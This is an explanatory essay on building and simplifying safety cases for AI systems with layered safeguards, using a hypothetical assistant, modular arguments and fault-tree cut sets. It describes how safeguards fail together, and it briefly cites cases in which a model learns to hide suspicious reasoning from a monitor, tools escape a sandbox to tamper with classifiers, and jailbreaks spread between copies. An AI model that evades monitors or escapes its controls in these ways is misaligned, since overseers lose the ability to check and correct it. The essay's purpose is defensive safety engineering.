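# Simplifying safety arguments for AI systems with many interacting safeguards

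## Safety cases and why they grow with every safeguard

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways for decades, and since 2024 AI companies and governments have been adapting the method to the most capable AI models. An AI company usually combines several safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and restricting what it can access. The safety case has to cover how these safeguards can fail together, weaken one another and change over time, and the number of these possibilities grows much faster than the number of safeguards. Safety engineers have ways to reduce that number, but they developed most of them for physical machines, and it is less clear how well they work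 when the safeguards are themselves trained models.

Much of the AI literature takes its definition from the UK Ministry of Defence. The ministry's Defence Standard 00-56, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes, requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" for a given application in a given environment. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide such a case into four parts:

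- The objective is what must hold for the system to count as safe enough, typically a limit on risk. In their worked sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths is one in ten million or higher.
- The argument gives the reasons for thinking that the system meets the objective.
- The evidence consists of the observable facts behind those reasons, such as test results, expert judgements and records of procedures.
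- The scope states the conditions under which all this holds: which model, which safeguards, who has access, for how long, and which changes call for a new case.

Reviewers presume the system unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise. The argument must also address outcomes, so it isn't enough for the developer to show that it ran the best available tests without establishing how much risk remains.

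A safety argument consists of claims, each of which needs support from evidence or from further claims, called subclaims. Suppose a developer claims that its assistant never destroys a customer's files without consent. It might support this with two subclaims, that every deletion command passes through a checking program and that the program blocks every deletion the customer has not confirmed. Engineers can support the first by inspecting the code and the second by running tests. Buhl and colleagues explain that a reviewer must separately check that the evidence supports each subclaim and that the subclaims together imply the claim. In this example they do not imply it, because the assistant could destroy a file by overwriting it with blank text, without issuing a deletion command. The developer needs a third subclaim about overwriting, and probably a fourth about moving files somewhere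 the customer cannot find them.

### From nuclear plants to AI models

The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In several other industries, assurance meant following fixed design rules. A series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, because a company could follow every rule without examining the safety of its system as a whole. Safety cases then spread to petrochemicals, rail, defence and, more recently, self-driving cars. However, Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do, and some critics say they create a false sense of assurance.

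*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to advanced AI with a framework of four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy, or that other, credible AI systems judge it to be safe. The first argument can be much shorter than the second, because a developer who can show through capability tests that a model is too weak to do serious harm need hardly mention safeguards. Once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, the case may rest mainly on its safeguards. This shift was under way by 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) records that three leading developers had strengthened the safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

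Developers have been slower to adopt safety cases than to discuss them. AISI started a programme in 2024 to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed, and by then Anthropic and Google DeepMind had put versions of the idea into their safety policies. In late 2025 Bengio and colleagues still described adoption as limited, and said it was contested whether the method suits general-purpose AI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Two months later OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

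Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think AI safety cases cover too little of a system's life. A traditional safety case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system is retired, while AI researchers have mostly written arguments for the moment of release. The group also objects to proposals for separate cases for separate stages, such as one for pretraining alone, because the stages depend on one another. This objection is relevant to any attempt at simplification, since splitting an argument is the obvious way to make it manageable but can easily hide how its parts are connected.

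### The example system

A hypothetical AI assistant illustrates the problem. A company hosts it on its own servers. The assistant answers users' typed requests and can use tools to run code, edit files and fetch web pages. The company uses six safeguards, which together form the assistant's stack. A safeguard is anything that prevents, blocks, detects or limits harm from the AI system.

| Label | Safeguard | What it does | Source of its behaviour |
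|---|---|---|---|
| R | Trained behaviour of the main model | Refuses harmful requests and keeps to actions that the user authorised | Training |
| I | Input classifier | Scores each request and blocks those above a threshold | Training |
| O | Output classifier | Scores each answer before the user sees it and blocks those above a threshold | Training |
| G | Gate on actions | Compares each proposed action with written rules and blocks violations | Code |
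| S | Sandbox | Confines the tools to a sealed environment, away from the company's other machines | Code |
| N | Network rules | Limit the outside addresses that the tools can reach | Code |

R, I and O are learned safeguards, which means that their behaviour comes from training. The company made I and O by fine-tuning one base model, which means training copies of it further on a narrower task. Both may therefore have inherited a weakness from the base model, such as a poor grasp of some rare language. C stands for this possible shared weakness, not a seventh safeguard, and is a reason why I and O might miss the same request.

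The argument has to cover two pathways, or routes from a starting event to a specified harm. R, I and O guard the pathway from a request for dangerous information to a harmful answer on the user's screen. R, G, S and N guard the pathway from the model attempting an unauthorised action to that action taking effect. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes how safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the parts the designer is responsible for. Here the boundary encloses the model and its six safeguards, but not the users or the rest of the internet.

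According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers typically use several mitigations as complementary layers. This practice is usually called defence in depth, and the reasoning behind it is sound, because if one layer fails, another may hold. But it is difficult to estimate how likely it is that every layer fails.

### Counting the possibilities

Suppose that at any given time each safeguard either works or fails. Six safeguards then have 2⁶ = 64 possible states. In one of these everything works, and in six exactly one safeguard fails. In the other 57, two or more fail: 15 pairs, 20 triples, 15 groups of four, six groups of five, and one state in which all six fail. In general, n safeguards have 2ⁿ possible states, and two or more safeguards fail in 2ⁿ − n − 1 of them. Adding just one more safeguard to the six would double the number of states to 128 and raise the number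 with multiple failures from 57 to 120.

If a harm gets through only when every safeguard on its pathway fails, 11 of the 64 states are dangerous. A harmful answer gets out in 8 states (R, I and O fail, and the other three may work or fail), an unauthorised action succeeds in 4, and one state belongs to both groups. The developer has to give reasons for believing that these 11 states are rare, and testing the six safeguards one at a time cannot show that they are. The developer could measure I and O separately with great care and still not know how often both miss the same request.

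The number of states also multiplies with pathways, model versions and deployment settings. With two pathways, three versions of the model in a year and two settings (say, a public chat product and a coding tool for employees), the 64 states become 12 × 64 = 768. This naive count includes every safeguard for both pathways. Three safeguards guard one pathway and four guard the other, so counting only those gives 8 + 16 = 24 states for each version and setting, or 144 in all. But the smaller count assumes that safeguards off a pathway don't affect those on it, and someone has to defend that assumption too.

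Three different things drive this growth, and it helps to keep them apart because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Combinations of failures are the most familiar kind of interaction between safeguards. Each safeguard behaves as it would alone, but we still need to know how often their failures coincide. This can happen by chance, but attackers also search for the dangerous combinations. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attacks designed to break each layer in turn got through several layers of safeguards.

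Two safeguards interact when the presence or training of one changes how well the other works. For example, developers can monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. If they also use what they find to train the model, Bengio and colleagues warn, the model may learn to leave the suspicious steps out of its reasoning while still producing the bad output. The training, which looks like an additional safeguard, would then make the monitor worse. A figure measured for one safeguard alone may therefore be wrong when the others are in use. To rule this out by brute force in the example system, the company would have to measure each of the six safeguards with every combination of the other five switched on or off, which is 32 measurements per safeguard and 192 in total. Engineers call a system complex when its parts interact so much that nobody can analyse them separately, and Buhl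 and colleagues think that frontier AI has many of the characteristics of such systems.

The remaining reason safety cases grow is that a developer changes its model every few months and offers it in several settings, and the argument for one variant may not hold for the next. OpenAI, for example, depends more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of the model's alignment (whether the model reliably acts as its developers intend). Alignment and system-level controls become more important as the model gains broader access in deployment. The argument for a later stage therefore differs in structure as well as numbers, because it relies mainly on a different safeguard. The guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026 cover only reinforcement learning training, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make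 training AI models safer*.

Learned safeguards also fail differently from the physical parts for which engineers developed much of their method. Engineers can use data from thousands of similar valves to estimate how many will corrode and stick in a year. A classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same text the same score every time, so whether it fails depends on the input, and a person who finds a text that gets through can reuse it. R is somewhat different, because the main model usually samples its answers at random and may refuse on one attempt and comply on the next. A new valve of the same make behaves much like the old one, but retraining a learned safeguard can change its behaviour on all inputs at once, including those that nobody meant to affect. Safety engineers usually concentrate on harm from the intended use of a system, as Long notes, whereas the harmful-answer pathway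 often begins with a user who is trying to defeat the stack.

### Shortening an argument without understating the risk

No company will write out 768 arguments, or even 144, so the safety case has to be shortened. Shortening it can introduce errors, and the direction of those errors matters. A conservative simplification shortens the argument in a way that can overstate the risk but cannot understate it.

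Take the sandbox. The company could leave S out of its estimate for the unauthorised action, as if the sandbox always failed. It would keep the sandbox running and simply claim no benefit from it. The number of states on that pathway falls from 16 to 8, and nobody has to work out how sandbox failures relate to failures of the gate or the network rules. The estimate can only rise, because

P(R, G, S and N all fail) ≤ P(R, G and N all fail).

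This holds however the safeguards depend on one another, because whenever all four fail, the other three fail too. But the resulting estimate may be much too high. A company that simplifies in this way too often may be unable to show that its system meets its objective, even when it does.

Now suppose the company leaves out C instead, treating I and O as unrelated and multiplying their failure probabilities. This also shortens the argument, but unlike the first omission, it can understate the risk. If the classifiers share a weakness, they will miss the same requests more often than the product implies, and the true risk may be far above the estimate. Forgetting a pathway has the same effect. To avoid studying C, the company can count I and O as one safeguard with the failure probability of the better one, since the two cannot both fail more often than the better one fails. This estimate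 is crude, but any error will be toward overstating the risk.

Conservatism can also shorten the argument when a model has many versions. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues have the developer allow for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, plus some further training, so that one safety case covers every version of the model up to that limit. This is conservative only if a less capable version is never more dangerous than a more capable one. In the sandbox example, the inequality applies to the system as it runs with the sandbox in place, so the company must measure R, G and N in that system. If it measures them with the sandbox switched off, and the model behaves differently there, the figures may be too low and the simplification is no longer conservative.

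## Dividing the argument into modules

A company can also shorten a reviewer's task, without leaving out any safeguard, by dividing the safety case into parts. The reviewer checks each part separately and then checks how the parts connect. Some division is unavoidable in long cases. *Hierarchical Safety Cases* (Denney and Whiteside, 2012) puts the typical safety case for a medium-sized North Sea production platform at 490 to 660 pages.

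### Reading a diagram

Engineers often draw a safety argument as a diagram. The most common notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. It uses a few shapes:

- A rectangle contains a goal, which is GSN's word for a claim.
- A parallelogram contains a strategy, the method for breaking a claim into subclaims.
- A circle contains evidence, such as a test report.
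- Rounded rectangles and ovals contain background: the context, the assumptions and the justifications.
- A small diamond attached to a shape means that this part of the argument is unfinished.

Arrows run down from each claim to whatever supports it. For the harmful-answer pathway of the example system, the top rectangle might read "The assistant rarely gives users dangerous information". A parallelogram below it would read "Argue over the three safeguards on this pathway". Three rectangles would follow, one each for the main model's trained refusals (R), the input classifier (I) and the output classifier (O). Circles at the bottom would contain test results.

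Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is an alternative notation with much the same content, but it uses "argument" in a narrow sense. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an argument as the rule that connects a claim with the subclaims or evidence below it.

Denney, Pai and Whiteside point out in *Formal Foundations for Hierarchical Safety Cases* that the GSN standard puts few restrictions on how a diagram's shapes connect and gives them no formal meaning. They add their own rules, for instance that one claim may lead to another only through a strategy. A computer can check these rules, but a diagram that passes can still contain a bad inference.

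### Modules and their interfaces

A modular argument takes four steps:

1. The company cuts the case into modules. In the example system, each safeguard gets one.
2. It writes an interface for each module. The interface contains a guarantee, which other modules may rely on, and the assumptions under which the guarantee holds.
3. It matches every assumption with another module's guarantee. If no module offers one, the assumption needs evidence of its own.
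4. It checks that the guarantees together imply the top claim.

Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. GSN has symbols for it, including a box for a module and an "away goal" for a claim that another module supports.

Here are possible interfaces for the input classifier (I) and the sandbox (S). T is the set of harmful requests on which the company tested I, and m is the miss rate the tests support, meaning the share of those requests that I lets through.

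| Module | Part | Statement | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Guarantee | I lets through at most a share m of harmful requests like those in T | Test results on T |
| I | Assumption | Every request reaches I complete, before the main model receives it | Inspection of the hosting software |
| I | Assumption | Users' harmful requests resemble those in T | No module; the company has to monitor real traffic |
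| I | Assumption | The model's tools cannot alter I's weights or threshold | Guarantee of S |
| S | Guarantee | Code run by a tool cannot read or change anything outside the sealed environment, except through its network connection | Inspection of settings; attempts to break out |
| S | Assumption | Every tool runs inside the sandbox | Guarantee of the gate on actions (G) |
| S | Assumption | The outside addresses that tools can reach offer no route back to the company's machines | Guarantee of the network rules (N) |
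| S | Assumption | The isolation software has no flaw that the model can exploit | No module; security testing |

Writing these interfaces reveals a dependency between safeguards on different pathways. The sandbox (S) guards the unauthorised-action pathway and the input classifier (I) guards the other, but I relies on S because a tool that escaped the sandbox might tamper with the machine that runs the classifier. This dependency contradicts the assumption behind the smaller count of 144 states, which was that safeguards off a pathway do not affect those on it.

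Links can also run in a circle. S relies on G to keep every tool inside the sandbox, and G probably relies on S, because an escaped tool could rewrite the file that holds G's rules. Such a circle is not always a mistake. If both safeguards work when the assistant starts, the first failure must be either one safeguard breaking while the other still works, or a single event breaking both at once, such as a faulty update to a machine that hosts them both. The reviewer has to rule out both kinds of failure.

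With interfaces in place, the reviewer no longer needs a separate argument for each of the 57 groups of two or more failures. Each of the six modules could rely on up to five others, which allows 6 × 5 = 30 links, so the reviewer has at most 36 modules and links to check before the final step to the top claim. Most of those links will not exist. The table contains three between modules (I on S, S on G and S on N), and G's reliance on S is a fourth. The reduction is greater for larger stacks. With ten safeguards, there are at most 100 modules and links to check, compared with 1,013 groups.

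The reviewer can skip the groups because the links show which failures spread. If G fails, the link from S to G is a reason to doubt S as well, but a failure of N is no reason to recheck I if no link connects them. This works only if the interfaces name every dependence. In the example system, the interface for I omits the base model that I shares with O. If the interface for O omits it too, the reviewer might multiply the two miss rates, ignoring the shared weakness C, even if both guarantees are true and every link is correct.

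The company could reduce this danger by listing in each interface the safeguard's base model, training data, supplier and host machine. Engineers can write this list without knowing whether sharing any of these ever causes safeguards to fail together. The list would show the reviewer the shared base model, but not a weakness that two separately built classifiers happened to learn from similar data.

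### Patterns and folded arguments

Many modules have the same structure. For both I and O, the company would claim a limited miss rate on a stated set of cases, cite test results and assume that real traffic resembles the tests. It can write this argument once, leave blanks for the details, and fill them in for each classifier. Engineers call a reusable fragment like this a pattern, while Lee and colleagues use "template" only for the blueprint of a complete case. Software can fill in some of the blanks. Denney (2022), in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, describes AdvoCATE, a NASA program that completes patterns automatically. Engineers have used it in safety work on unmanned aircraft.

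Patterns save writing and give reviewers a familiar layout, but an omission in a pattern is repeated in every module that uses it. For example, if the classifier pattern has no blank for the base model, the modules for I and O will both omit it.

Hierarchical safety cases deal with length in another way, by letting a reader fold a section of the diagram into one shape and open it again to see the detail. Denney and Whiteside tried this on the safety case for Swift, an unmanned NASA aircraft. A program had generated a proof that the autopilot computed the aileron controls correctly, but the proof was too detailed for people to read. Once the researchers folded away the trivial steps, the main line of the proof followed the structure of the computation.

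Denney and colleagues later defined exact rules for folding. A reader may fold part of an argument into a claim, a strategy or a piece of evidence, but a part folded into a piece of evidence must be complete, meaning that every path inside it ends in evidence. If anything inside a folded part is unfinished, the whole part counts as unfinished, so folding cannot hide a missing branch. The researchers also proved that unfolding always gives back an ordinary safety case.

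These rules cover only the form of the argument, so a circle that contains a poor test still counts as evidence. Denney and colleagues say that someone must still review the entire case. Folding reduces how much a reader sees at once, whereas a modular argument is meant to reduce how many combinations anyone has to check.

They place assumptions inside the folded shape, so a reader who saw only the folded version of the argument for I would not see the assumption that users' requests resemble T. An interface has to show that assumption. Their formal definition also makes the argument a tree, in which two claims cannot rest on the same piece of evidence, although AdvoCATE allows this. In a strict tree, I and O are on separate branches, so there is no natural place for a fact about the base model they share.

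### Single subsystems first, then interactions

Clymer and colleagues divide an AI deployment differently. Developers first describe everything they want to deploy, including models, other software and people. They then specify the unacceptable outcomes and justify their assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders cannot steal the model's weights. Next, they split the deployment into subsystems and assess the risk from each one acting alone. Finally, they assess the risk from several subsystems acting together.

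A subsystem in this scheme might be one copy of a model and a classifier that monitors its outputs. The example assistant with all six safeguards would be a single subsystem, and the company might run thousands of copies. The scheme therefore makes it easier to argue about many copies, but it does not separate the safeguards within each one.

The simplest estimate for single subsystems treats them as independent. If each of n subsystems has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is

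1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 1% and 1,000 copies, catastrophe is almost certain. Clymer and colleagues reject this model because developers would react to failed attempts. They consider a strict policy under which the company withdraws all its AI systems as soon as it catches one competent attempt. A catastrophe then happens only if some attempt succeeds before the company catches any. If attempts are alike and independent, and continue until one succeeds or the company catches one, the probability is

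P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)].

Suppose 1% of attempts succeed, the company catches 50%, and the other 49% fail unnoticed. The risk is then 0.01 / 0.51, or about 2%. This calculation assumes the attempts are independent, but Clymer and colleagues do not think they would be, since a model could learn about the safeguards from attempts that fail unnoticed. They suggest giving the model a generous number of practice attempts before measuring its success rate.

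The low figure also depends on the attempts coming one after another. If a thousand copies act at once, the company has no time to react to the first failure. Clymer and colleagues treat this as a risk from interacting subsystems. They also include copies that pool their knowledge to design a weapon, and jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safety training) that spread between AI systems. For each strategy, the developer estimates whether the systems could carry it out and whether they would. One method is to measure how the quality of the copies' bioweapons research changes as their number grows from ten to a hundred to a thousand.

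Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a large group of AI systems is much harder to test than a single one, and they do not claim that their list of strategies is complete. So the division makes the first part of the analysis manageable but leaves most of the difficulty in the second. One defence they suggest against spreading jailbreaks is to show that the systems have different vulnerabilities. A company that runs thousands of copies of one model could hardly claim this, because the copies have the same weights.

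### Reusable parts for AI arguments

Lee and colleagues tried to supply standard parts for AI safety cases. They reviewed 112 studies, some about older safety engineering, and sorted the claims, arguments and evidence into categories. The categories overlap deliberately because one argument can serve more than one purpose.

| Type | Meaning | Example from the stack |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion-based claim | The system is safe, either outright or compared with another | The new version of O is at least as safe as the old one |
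| Constrained claim | The system is safe within stated limits | I misses at most a share m of requests like those in T |
| Capability-limited claim | The system is safe because it cannot do certain things | Tools cannot reach the company's other machines |
| Demonstrative argument | Several layers of safeguards together meet the safety criteria | If R complies with a harmful request, O may still block the answer |
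| Comparative argument | The system is no worse than a baseline | O's new version misses no more test cases than its old one |
| Risk-based argument | The estimated risk is below a limit, or the developer followed an accepted risk framework | The yearly probability of harm is below the company's limit |
| Causal argument | The developer found the cause of a failure and removed it | I missed encoded text, so the company now decodes requests first |
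| Capability-oriented argument | Controls or the model's own behaviour limit what it can do | S and N confine what the tools can reach |
| Normative argument | The system conforms to a recognised standard | The sandbox meets an industry security standard |

The evidence falls into seven families: tests of behaviour, comparisons with other systems, risk models, expert judgement, formal proofs, data from real use, and analysis of the model's internal workings. Lee and colleagues build four patterns from these parts. The patterns cover dangers that developers discover only through testing, tasks with no agreed right answer, repeated updates, and decisions based on numerical thresholds. A full safety case can combine several patterns as modules.

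Their case study applies the second pattern to an AI model that replaced one of two human reviewers of bids for government contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, the human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and the human-AI pairs 2.8% of the time, both under the 5% limit. The difference is less than half a bid in 200, so it supports the claim that the human-AI pairs were about as consistent as the human pairs, but not that they were more consistent. Two reviewers can also agree on a wrong score. The study shows that people can fill in the pattern for a real task, but the task did not involve interacting safeguards.

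The barrier argument is the most tempting part of the collection to use for a stack. It is a demonstrative argument in which several independent safeguards back each other up. Lee and colleagues class its reasoning as deductive, and the deduction holds if the safeguards are independent, but the pattern does not establish that they are. If the company used it for R, I and O without further evidence, it would be assuming away their shared weakness C, and the argument works only if that weakness is absent.

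The review also found that studies often don't report how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence is. At most 10% linked their claims to monitoring after release. Without that link, an assumption such as "users' harmful requests resemble those in T" could stop being true without anyone noticing.

### Guarantees without a full specification

Modular arguments work best when engineers can specify each part in full. The sandbox comes close because its designers decided in advance what code inside it may access, and the rule covers every program, including ones nobody has thought of. The guarantee can still fail if the isolation software has a flaw, but its intended behavior is clear.

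Nobody can write a comparable specification for a learned safeguard. The company can list forbidden subjects for I, but it cannot set out the correct score for every text, and even if it could, training would not make the classifier match those scores exactly. The same is true of R. Lee and colleagues note that developers train large models on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and discover afterwards what the models can do. The guarantee for I therefore has to take the form "at most m on requests like those in T".

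Because m is above zero, anything that relies on I has to allow for some misses. The reference to T is a bigger problem, because a module's assumptions should ideally rest on other modules' guarantees, and no module can guarantee what users will type. Users are outside the system's boundary, and some will look for requests unlike any the company tested.

The set of cases also has to fit the safeguard's place in the stack. O only receives answers to requests that passed I, and the harmful ones among them are answers that R failed to refuse. If the company tests O on a general collection of harmful answers, the guarantee may cover cases that O rarely receives. The interface for R needs even more detail. Lee and colleagues stress that instructions, retrieved documents and tools affect a model so strongly that developers cannot judge its safety apart from the system around it. A guarantee for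 R should therefore specify the company's standing instructions to the model and the tools it can use, and it may no longer hold when the company adds a tool, even if the weights stay the same.

Interfaces are still worth writing for learned safeguards because they help the company trace which safeguards rely on which and find unsupported assumptions. But a learned safeguard is harder to replace than a physical part. A new valve that meets the old specification can usually replace the old one without anyone rechecking the rest of the argument. Two input classifiers can have the same miss rate on T but miss entirely different requests, so a replacement for I could meet the same guarantee and still share more misses with O than I did.

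### The York critique

Feakins and colleagues, from the University of York, doubt that AI researchers have adopted enough of the safety case method to justify using the name. Arguments for AI safety cases rely on the record of safety cases in other industries, and Feakins and colleagues argue that this record does not support AI safety cases that leave out the techniques behind it. An aircraft, for example, is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it did not crash in tests.

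Some of Feakins and colleagues' complaints concern notation. One published template for AI cyber risks, which uses CAE, links evidence directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Feakins and colleagues consider the missing argument between the two a core part of the method. Denney and colleagues' rules for GSN, another notation, do allow a claim to rest directly on evidence. But a reader of any notation needs to know why the evidence is enough, and a test result alone cannot explain that for a claim as broad as "no risk". Feakins and colleagues also report that none of the AI safety-case work they surveyed had gone through formal peer review, probably because the field moves so fast.

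Their objection to separate cases for separate stages is compatible with modules. Their GSN example divides the argument into two hazards, a model that hides its true aims and a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, and then divides the controls into development, deployment and post-deployment. All of these remain in one argument, so a reviewer can follow a decision from one stage to the next. In the example system, the shared weakness C comes from a development decision to use one base model for both classifiers. A case that begins with development would have a place to record and question that choice, while one that begins with tests of the finished classifiers could easily omit it.

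Defenders of the AI work can reply that researchers write these early documents as sketches to find gaps. Two years before the York paper, Clymer and colleagues offered theirs as a foundation for discussion and conceded that important arguments might still be missing. Feakins and colleagues also hope their example will help developers notice gaps in their work. The reply is fair when a sketch's gaps are visible, as in a GSN diagram that marks unfinished claims with diamonds, but weaker when a diagram supports a broad claim directly with a test result, because that branch looks finished. If a company uses a sketch to justify releasing a model, the gaps matter for that decision as well as for research.

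## Reducing combinations of failures with fault trees

The interfaces between modules show which safeguards rely on one another, but not which combinations of failures lead to harm. Engineers find those combinations by drawing a fault tree. They start from the harm, called the top event, and trace it back through its causes to basic events, the failures they do not break down further.

Fault trees were popular in US aerospace and missile programmes by the mid-1960s. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, recount that an early calculation for the Apollo project gave an unacceptably low probability of taking astronauts to the Moon and back safely. The result discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry adopted it after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and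 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its *Fault tree handbook* in 1981.

### Drawing the tree

A basic fault tree connects events with two kinds of gate. The event above an OR gate happens if at least one of the events below it happens, while the event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen.

For the example system, the fault tree covers a hostile session in which a user tries both pathways, asking for dangerous information and pushing the model towards an unauthorised action. The top event is that at least one attempt succeeds. Each letter now stands for a failure. C means that the session exploits the weakness the two classifiers inherited from their base model, so both miss it. I and O mean that the input and output classifiers, respectively, miss it for separate reasons.

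- Harm occurs (OR)
  - A dangerous answer reaches the user (AND)
    - R
    - The input classifier misses the request (OR): I, C
    - The output classifier misses the answer (OR): O, C
  - An unauthorised action takes effect (AND)
    - R
    - G
    - The action has a way out (OR): S, N

The earlier count of 11 dangerous states among 64 assumed that an unauthorised action succeeds only if R, G, S and N all fail. In the fault tree, the action succeeds if R and G fail along with either S or N, because the sandbox (S) and the network rules (N) block different routes. If S fails, the action can reach the company's other machines even while the network rules hold, and if N fails, it can reach a forbidden outside address from inside an intact sandbox. This raises the count of dangerous states to 17.

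### Deriving the minimal cut sets

A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the harm. It is minimal if the harm no longer follows once any one event is removed from the set. Boolean algebra turns the tree into a list of these sets, with a plus sign for OR and letters side by side for AND. Both classifiers miss when

(I + C)(O + C) = IO + IC + CO + CC = C + IO.

CC is just C, since an event together with itself is the same event. IC and CO disappear because C has already happened whenever either of them happens. The whole tree then becomes

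Harm = R(C + IO) + RG(S + N) = RC + RIO + RGS + RGN.

Seven basic events can combine in 2⁷ = 128 ways, 49 of which cause harm. These 49 are exactly the combinations that contain at least one of the four minimal cut sets, so a reviewer can cover them all by understanding those four.

Software can do the same work with lists. PTC's *MOCUS* describes a widely known algorithm that starts with the top event and replaces each gate with its inputs. An OR gate splits one list into several, and an AND gate makes a list longer. Finally, the program deletes any list that contains a shorter one. In the example, it would produce six lists and delete RIC and RCO.

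The algebra works only if each event has the same name throughout the tree. Suppose separate teams write the modules for the two classifiers, and one labels the base model's weakness C₁ while the other labels it C₂. The algebra then counts one failure as two, and the cut set RC becomes RC₁C₂, which looks much less likely. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn about this mistake and advise engineers to agree on names before they build the tree, because renaming events afterwards is difficult and tends to introduce more errors.

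Even without any numbers, the list of cut sets shows how much defence in depth the company has. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that extremely high safety typically requires defence in depth. Three safeguards stand between a user and a dangerous answer, but the cut set RC has only two events, so for some requests the company has only two layers of protection. Cut sets are also useful after an accident. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) shows how they give rise to the actual causes of the failure.

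### Putting numbers on the cut sets

The following probabilities are invented and apply to one hostile session that tries both pathways. R is 0.1, I and O are 0.05 each, C is 0.01, G is 0.1, S is 0.01 and N is 0.005.

| Cut set | What happens | Calculation | Probability | Share of sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC | The model complies and the shared weakness blinds both classifiers | 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.001 | 71% |
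| RIO | The model complies and the classifiers miss for separate reasons | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.00025 | 18% |
| RGS | The model attempts the action, the gate passes it and the sandbox fails | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.0001 | 7% |
| RGN | The model attempts the action, the gate passes it and the network rules fail | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 | 0.00005 | 4% |
| Sum | | | 0.0014 | 100% |

The estimate is 1.4 harmful sessions in every thousand hostile ones. It is slightly too high, because a session in which two cut sets occur counts twice. If the basic events are independent, the exact figure is about 1.395 per thousand.

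Adding the probabilities of the cut sets is a conservative simplification, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities, however the events depend on one another. Multiplying probabilities within a cut set is not conservative in general, because it assumes that the failures are independent. A user skilled enough to get past the model's refusals may well be better than average at getting past a classifier too. Without any assumption about dependence, the company can only say that a cut set is no more likely than its least likely event. This gives upper bounds of 0.01 for RC, 0.05 for RIO, 0.01 for RGS and 0.005 for RGN, or 0.075 in total. That is more than 50 times the first estimate of 0.0014, which is so low mainly because it assumes independence.

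If the company leaves the shared weakness, C, out of the tree, the sum falls to 0.0004 and understates the risk by a factor of 3.5. Splitting C into C₁ and C₂ understates the risk almost as much, giving a sum of 0.00051.

Dependencies between modules can also change the cut sets. The sandbox module rests on the assumption that the gate sends every tool into the sandbox. In the tree above, G means only that the gate approves an action it should block. If the same failure also let the tool start outside the sandbox, G would cause S, and RGS would shrink to RG. RG alone has a probability of 0.01, seven times the present total. The gate and the sandbox also rely on each other, which creates a loop. Stamatelatos and colleagues break such loops by counting only failures that begin inside one system as causes of failure in the other.

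### Handling larger trees

The example has only four cut sets, but Stamatelatos and colleagues report that some large fault trees have had more than a million. Programs handle such trees by discarding cut sets whose probability falls below a cutoff, such as 10⁻¹². This lowers the estimate, so the company needs an upper limit on the probability it has discarded. A program can calculate one without listing every discarded set. If it abandons a branch after finding that every cut set in it contains the same three events, the whole branch can add no more than the probability that all three happen. Adding these limits to the shortened sum makes it conservative again. In the example, a cutoff of 0.00008 would remove RGN and leave 0.00135, and adding back 0.00005 would restore the original bound.

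A cutoff is only as reliable as the probability estimates it uses. Before anyone had noticed C, the estimate for RIO was 0.00025, so a cutoff of 0.0003 would have removed it. The true probability that the model complies and both classifiers miss is about 0.00125, so the program would have discarded the largest risk in the tree.

Engineers also prune fault trees by hand. One ground rule that Stamatelatos and colleagues list is to stop developing an AND gate with four or more inputs if the tree already contains combinations of fewer failures that cause harm. The rule applies only if the inputs share no hardware. For learned safeguards, the company would have to add the condition that the safeguards share no base model or training data, which is harder to establish than the absence of a shared power supply.

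Independent subtrees offer a reduction with no loss at all. A subtree is independent if none of its basic events appear elsewhere in the tree. Once R is taken outside the brackets, the example becomes

Harm = R × [(C + IO) + G(S + N)].

The classifier part contains C, I and O, and the action part contains G, S and N. Each part has eight combinations, and combining their two results with R adds another eight, so the company checks 24 combinations instead of 128. It can also revise one part without changing the other. If the company later discovers that the parts depend on each other, for example because a tool can alter a classifier, it can no longer treat them separately.

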